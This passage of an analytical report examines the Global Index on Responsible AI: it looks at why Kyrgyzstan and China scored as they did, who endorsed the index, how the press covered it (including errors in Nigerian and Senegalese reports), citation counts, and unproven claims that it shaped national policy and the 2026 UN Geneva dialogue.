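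The most likely reason for Kyrgyzstan's high score is its new Digital Code, which the president signed on 31 July 2025, two months before GIRAI's evidence period ended. Komarova's *In Kyrgyzstan, the Digital Code was adopted* notes that the code includes rules on the use of AI and criteria for assessing risk. It also covers personal and biometric data, e-governance and government information systems, according to Kabar's *Digital Code of Kyrgyzstan comes into force in 2026*. This one law could therefore have earned points on many of GIRAI's topics. It is also binding, and 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces fines for digital violations* describes penalties of up to 65,000 soms (about $740) for breaking digital rules.

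But the code came into force only in 2026, after the evidence period had ended, so GIRAI's researcher could count it as a law but could hardly have seen it working. It is doubtful that it will work. The World Justice Project (2025), which surveys the rule of law, ranks the country 104th of 143 overall and 123rd for regulatory enforcement. The first edition's coefficient would have reduced the score of a country with such weak institutions. The press release for the second edition does not mention such an adjustment.

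Singapore has mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI, so a measure that awards points for laws might well rank it lower. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, so it more likely loses points on civil society engagement, one of GIRAI's three pillars, because independent groups have little room to challenge the government. GIRAI's coverage of government misuse of AI may also lower China's score.

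A Chinese research centre rates China very differently from GIRAI. Its own index of AI governance, published in July 2026, placed China second to the United States. *Report ranks nation second after US* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) describes a measure that rewards balanced growth and the sharing of AI's benefits, as well as risk management. Both indices are meant to measure governance, but GIRAI's makers start from individual rights and give much less credit for development.

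Differences of purpose can explain China's position, but they do not fully explain the Kyrgyz Republic's. Oxford's governance pillar covers a subject close to GIRAI's, yet it gives the country 30.98, less than half of Singapore's score. Oxford's researchers may have missed the code or given it little credit because it was not yet in force. GIRAI's single local researcher may also have been generous. The Center could help settle this by publishing the evidence behind GIRAI's Kyrgyz score.

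## Who has used the index, and to what effect

International organisations have praised GIRAI, the press has covered it, and some academics have used it. Its effect on what governments do is much less certain, because the main claims of influence come from organisations that helped make it.

### Endorsements

The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that promotes international cooperation, gave the project its Scale Up Award in 2022. The first results were still two years away, so the award was for the plan. Justin Vaïsse, the Forum's director general, later wrote the foreword to the first report.

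When the Forum announced the index in *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024), it quoted a different part of the foreword, in which Vaïsse called on all countries to adopt enforceable rules. Vaïsse also promised that participants in the Paris AI summit of February 2025 would take such goals seriously. A study showing that most governments were doing too little was useful to the Forum because it was contributing to that summit.

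USAID, which had helped fund the index, also praised it. Martin's *(Ir)Responsible AI* describes the launch of the first edition at a conference run by Martin's company, TechChange. Sabeen Dhanani, deputy director of USAID's technology division, told the audience that to choose a way forward on AI "we need to see where we currently stand". This is a good argument for measuring countries, but it doesn't show that GIRAI measures them well.

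Martin also writes that nearly six billion people live in countries without adequate policies or oversight to protect their rights from AI. In the first report, that figure was the number of people in countries scoring 50 or less. Nobody has shown that protection becomes adequate above that score.

Two outsiders wrote forewords to the second edition's report. One of them, Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), called the lack of disclosure about governments' own algorithms one of the index's most consequential findings. UNDP has ties to the project, since one of its experts advised the team on method and Adams advises a UNDP programme on AI trust and safety.

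Opp also warned readers not to treat a low implementation score as a sign of low ambition. Poor countries often lack the money, infrastructure and technical staff to carry out their policies, and have little bargaining power with technology suppliers. This caution is useful when reading the ranking, in which Africa has the lowest average.

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, wrote the other foreword. Dhar puts more weight on bargaining power and rejects the idea that the Global South mainly needs help to catch up. He cites Peru's comprehensive and binding AI law as evidence that legal skill is not the problem. But if Peru could pass such a law, weak bargaining power cannot be the whole explanation.

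Dhar also used the results to criticise other funders. The researchers found activity on AI literacy in 106 countries but independent oversight bodies in only 28, and Dhar argues that funders have preferred projects that are easy to measure and upset nobody. This is a plausible interpretation, but the index does not track what funders pay for.

### Press coverage

Much of the coverage of the second edition repeated material from the Global Center on AI Governance. A distribution company sent out the Center's press release, and the EU-Africa Chamber's website ran it in full. Financial Nigeria's report used almost the same headline as the release.

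Other Nigerian outlets led with their country's rank, 38th in the world and first in Africa, but described it differently. Nnamani (2026), in *Nigeria tops Africa, ranks 38th globally in AI governance*, was fairly accurate about what the rank measured. Alabi-Henry (2026) left the word "responsible" out of the headline, *Nigeria Leads Africa In Latest Global AI Rankings*, which makes the result sound like a measure of the country's strength in AI. Eleanya (2026), in *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI*, presented the ranking as a race in which Nigeria had overtaken Egypt and Kenya.

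The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times gave more detail in a story republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). It included Nigeria's score on each of the five dimensions:

| Dimension | Nigeria's score |
|---|---|
| AI Use in Public Service | 23.65 |
| Labour and Skills | 40.85 |
| Ethics and Sustainability | 49.63 |
| Inclusion and Diversity | 52.06 |
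| Trust and Safety | 63.45 |
| **Overall** | **45.93** |

The overall score is the simple average of the five dimensions, so Nigeria's strong result on trust and safety made up for a very weak one on public services. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the methodology for the second edition, lists the policy indicators for the public service dimension as training for public servants, disclosure of government algorithms, and procurement. The dimension does not measure how much AI a government uses.

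Nigeria also appears to have lost no points for misuse of AI. Adeleke and colleagues deduct a penalty from a country's final score if they find evidence that its government has deployed AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Given the averages, Nigeria's final score is too high to include such a penalty.

The Premium Times story also contained errors. It put South Africa second in Africa with 29.68, but the Center's release gives second place to Egypt with 41.26. Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco also scored above the global average of about 35, so South Africa ranked seventh at best. The story gave Norway's score as 74.20 instead of 74.66.

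A headline on the Senegalese site PressAfrik also contradicted the release. Camara (2026), in *Indice mondial sur l'IA responsable*, named Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as the three leading countries. Neither Côte d'Ivoire nor Senegal is in the Center's African top five, and both rank behind Ghana and Benin within West Africa.

Some journalists did more than report a country's rank. Whitehead, writing for iAfrica a month after the release, distinguished governance from deployment in the headline. Computable did even better in 2024 when it reminded readers of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because this checked the score against something that had happened to people.

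IDFI's 2024 explanation of Georgia's result is probably the fullest for any single country. IDFI traced the score to particular laws and pointed out their limits. The data protection law, for example, does not deal with compensation for damage caused by AI. IDFI also compared Georgia with its neighbours and noted that Russia and Turkey were missing from the index.

IDFI told its readers that it was one of the index's regional partners, so it was not an outside critic. Its article explains well why Georgia scored 17.83, but IDFI did not examine whether that score was right.

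In its 2025/2026 annual report, the Center lists 12 items of media coverage about GIRAI from the year to February 2026, before the second edition came out. Two are by organizations the Center counts as partners, LIRNEasia and the Open Data Charter. Most of the others are from blogs, foundations and campaign groups, and only The Kenya Wall Street is clearly a news outlet. The first edition's launch may have had wider coverage, since Martin mentions a report by Politico.

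### Citations

The Center also reports that more than 30 publications from over 20 countries cited GIRAI in 2025/2026. It names the OECD, UNDP, UNICEF's research office Innocenti, the Brookings Institution, *Nature*, Meta, and the governments of New Zealand and Australia among those citing the index. The same report gives a larger figure of 97 independent sources for citations of all the Center's work.

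These counts show that the index is known well beyond the people who made it, but not how anyone used it, because a passing mention and a full analysis of the data each count as one citation. The Center gives titles for only three of the works: the study by Kumar and colleagues, an article on the Dutch public sector and another on AI law in the Indo-Pacific.

Some of those named also have connections to the Center. Meta commissioned a report from the Center on AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, and a Meta policy director sits on the Center's advisory board. An article in *Nature Computational Science* has almost 70 authors, including Center staff, but it is unclear from the annual report whether this article is the *Nature* citation.

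The Center does not list the OECD, UNICEF, Brookings or the governments of Australia and New Zealand as partners or funders, so citations by these bodies would be better evidence of independent interest than citations by bodies it does list. But the Center does not name the documents that contain these citations. A government makes much less use of the index by quoting its own rank in a speech than by using the evidence to find gaps in its law.

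Kumar and colleagues, writing in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, made more substantial use of GIRAI, as did Levy Yeyati and Puerta Pereira. All three works needed GIRAI for their argument and either criticized it or listed its limitations. They are better evidence of the index's value to researchers than the citation count.

### Effects on national policy

The East-West Management Institute (EWMI), an American non-profit and partner in the index, makes the boldest claim about its effect on policy. According to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, the first edition "informed AI policy development in countries such as Kenya and Colombia", but EWMI does not name a law, strategy or official in either country. It also says the index covers more than 140 countries, though neither edition covered that many.

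The claim about Kenya is plausible because the index's makers have good contacts there. One of their partners, the Local Development Research Institute, is Kenyan, and the Center runs the secretariat of a network of African and Asian AI policymakers that includes Kenya.

These contacts make it harder to tell what the index itself contributed. Kenyan officials could take advice from the Center's staff without looking at their country's score. The Center's work in Africa also includes training courses, a toolkit for data protection authorities and a research programme on AI safety, any of which might influence policy.

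Good evidence would be a national strategy that cites GIRAI, or an official's statement that a low score led to a new rule. Without such evidence, the only support for the claim is EWMI's word. In the second edition, Kenya ranked third in Africa and Colombia ranked fourth in Latin America and the Caribbean, but they might have done as well without the index.

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, publicly welcomed the country's rise of 42 places in the index and attributed it to "deliberate work", allAfrica reports. He also mentioned the national AI strategy and a programme to train three million people in technical skills.

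Some of the improvement is probably real. Nigeria's AI strategy and a directive on data protection both date from 2025, and the researchers credited the country for both. But Tijani's figure, which implies that Nigeria was 80th in the first edition, compares ranks from two different measures.

Adeleke and colleagues also added indicators that have little to do with AI policy, such as the affordability of devices and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. A country's rank could therefore change without any new decision by its government. Recalculating Nigeria's 2024 result with the new method, as far as the old evidence allows, would show how much of the rise was due to policy.

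Tijani used a good rank to defend programmes that the government already had, so the minister's reaction is not evidence that the index changed Nigerian policy either. Nothing he said suggests that the government changed its plans in pursuit of a rank, as Levy Yeyati's charge that governments "invest for the index" would require.

A minister whose country has just ranked first in Africa has an obvious reason to praise the index. A detailed response from a government whose country had dropped, such as the United States, which fell from fifth place, would be a better test of the index, particularly if it disputed specific pieces of evidence.

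### UNESCO and other indices

EWMI also claims that UNESCO has featured the index in its reports and that other global indices have integrated it. UNESCO would have good reason to mention GIRAI, whose makers translated UNESCO's own Recommendation into indicators. The Center also lists UNESCO as a partner and has Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted the Recommendation, on its advisory board. A mention in a UNESCO report would therefore be weak evidence of independent approval.

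The claim about other indices matters more because, if it is true, any errors in GIRAI's data would carry over into other rankings. EWMI does not name the indices. Adeleke and colleagues explain how GIRAI complements six other measures, including those of Stanford, Oxford Insights and the OECD. They do not say that any of the six uses GIRAI's data, although that discussion would have been a natural place to mention it.

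Levy Yeyati's proposed composite would draw on GIRAI, but a proposal is not an index in use.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The Center planned to launch the second edition alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

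Adams and Grossman presented the index in Geneva that week, but this does not show that it influenced the UN meeting. If Financial Nigeria's publication date of 8 July is right, the Center published the results the day after the dialogue ended. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists human rights, children and help for developing countries among the main themes of the co-chairs' summary. GIRAI covers similar topics, but CADE does not mention it.

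Richardson, a participant, does not mention the index either in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an account of the second day. Richardson reports a complaint that many African countries sign treaties and then fail to put them into practice at home. This is very close to GIRAI's main finding about implementation, but delegates could have known it from many other sources. Neither account is complete enough to rule out that someone cited the index.

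The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Delegates will have had ten months to read the second edition by then, so the meeting will be a fairer test of whether they find it useful.
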